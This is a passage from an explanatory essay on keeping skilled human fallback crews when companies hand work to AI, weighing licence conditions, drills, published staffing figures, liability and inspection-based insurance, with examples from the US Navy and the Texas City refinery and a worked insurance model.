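Hauptman advises companies to find out why they are short of people before they fill the gap with AI. If poor pay or conditions put candidates off, the company should improve those, because giving AI work that suits people may make the remaining staff fear for their jobs and leave. If young people avoid the job for reasons the company can't change, AI may be a sensible solution. But a company that uses AI because nobody wants to learn the job will also have trouble finding people to take over when the AI fails. It could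 pay a few people extra to stay qualified, or design a reversion mode that uses skills its other staff already have.

### Rules, drills, publication and liability

Licence conditions have the best record of the available remedies, although nobody has compared similar plants with and without them. A US reactor can't drop below its four licensed operators to save money, and Bruce Power had to answer its regulator's objections. The advice to put a second operator on startups at the Texas City refinery was not binding. But enforcing a licence condition takes inspectors who understand the work. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration inspected the refinery several times before 2005 without identifying the danger of a catastrophe, and CSB found that few of the agency's inspectors were trained for complex plants. Most companies that hand office work or software to AI have no licence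 that covers staffing.

Integrated drills can show that a crew has no spare members, as Pickering's did, but they protect a staffing minimum only if they take place. BP's files recorded a drill programme that auditors couldn't find, so a regulator should send someone to watch the drills.

Publishing staffing figures has had mixed results in the Navy. GAO warned publicly about overworked crews in May 2017, a month before the *Fitzgerald* collision, and by September the Defense Department had carried out only one of 14 related recommendations. The Navy later recalculated the crew needed for its main class of destroyer and added 32 people, about 10%. By 2023 its surface ships averaged 14 more sailors each than in the summer of 2017, according to Military Times' *Watchdog* (2023). That increase followed 17 deaths as well as the published reports, so it can't be attributed to publication alone.

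The Navy also shows how a published figure can mislead. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2021) found that the Navy had been comparing its crews with the number of positions it had funded rather than the larger number its own studies called for. By that larger number, the average shortfall rose from 8% in October 2016 to 15% in September 2020, though some of the rise may reflect higher requirements rather than smaller crews. In November 2023 the Navy was still short 13,674 enlisted sailors, about 16% of the number it needed, according to The Columbian's *Sailor shortage is undermining Navy's ability to keep ships combat ready*.

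The Navy's counting rules further weaken its figures by letting some junior sailors fill senior posts on paper. As of May 2026, GAO was still waiting for proof that the Navy had stopped using those rules in its reports to Congress. An AI-run site that published its staffing would likewise have to leave out anyone who fills a post only on paper and compare the rest with the number its reversion mode requires.

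Liability directly changes the incentive to cut staff. If courts made the company in the opening example pay $66 million or more for each failure, instead of $40 million, it would want to keep the four posts. But a company with only $50 million can't pay more than that, so raising liability above $50 million gives it no further reason to keep them. Large companies can pay but may ignore the risk, as BP seems to have done. The refinery's $21 million fine was the largest the safety agency had ever issued, yet it was less than 2% of the losses from the explosion. The prospect of such a fine would hardly have influenced a manager who had disregarded a possible loss of $1.5 billion.

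### Insurance that checks for skill

Insurance could help, because insurers can charge higher annual premiums for small or unpractised crews, so operators pay more for them even before an accident. It can also make matters worse by covering losses that result from staffing cuts. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) models when insurance has each effect for professional firms, such as radiology groups, whose staff are supposed to catch an AI's mistakes.

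Suppose two radiology groups each promise to pay a client $1 million for each provable AI error they miss, and the AI makes such errors in 1% of cases. One group keeps its staff in practice and misses 20% of the errors, while the other has let its skill fade and misses 60%. The promise costs the first group an average of $2,000 per case and the second $6,000. The unpractised group can't afford to make large promises, so clients can treat a large promise as a sign of skill.

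If both groups insure the whole promise, an insurer that doesn't inspect them might charge each $4,000 per case. The promise then costs both the same, so clients can't use it to tell which group is practised, and the practised group's premiums help cover the other's mistakes. An insurer that inspects their training logs, drills and rosters can charge the practised group $2,000 and the other $6,000, which restores the financial reward for keeping skill.

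In Bauer's model, the most a promise can do to distinguish skilled firms from unskilled ones depends on

*W* + (1 + λ)*qK*,

where *W* is the firm's own money at risk, *K* is the insurer's, λ is the insurer's markup and *q* is the chance that an inspection reveals how skilled the firm is. If a firm has $10 million of its own at risk, the insurer adds $50 million and the markup is 20%, the total is $10 million without inspection. It is $40 million if inspections work half the time and $70 million if they always work. Doubling the insurer's money without inspection leaves it at $10 million. Uninspected insurance therefore adds nothing to a client's ability to tell the firms apart, however much of it a firm buys.

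Inspection has limits. The more risk a firm passes to an insurer, the less it gains from staying skilled, because it also pays the insurer's markup. Insurers may inspect too little, since clients get much of the benefit without paying them for it. If inspection results become public, clients can rely on them and no longer need the promise.

The model is theoretical, and Bauer's figures come from a constructed scenario. The model also depends on clients being able to prove that an AI error harmed them, which would be difficult if a whole region lost its water supply and several companies blamed each other. The insurance market is still developing. Policies that specifically cover AI liability, with limits of tens of millions of dollars, appeared in 2025 and 2026. Some general liability policies began to exclude generative AI in January 2026.

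An insurer of an AI-run plant would need different information than an insurer of radiologists, because the plant's staff have to run the process as well as catch mistakes. The insurer could offer a lower premium to a plant whose minimum crew passes an unannounced drill with the AI switched off. The discount would have to be large enough to change the company's staffing decision. In the opening example, keeping the four posts costs the company $1.3 million a year more than it saves, so a discount of $500,000 would not be enough.
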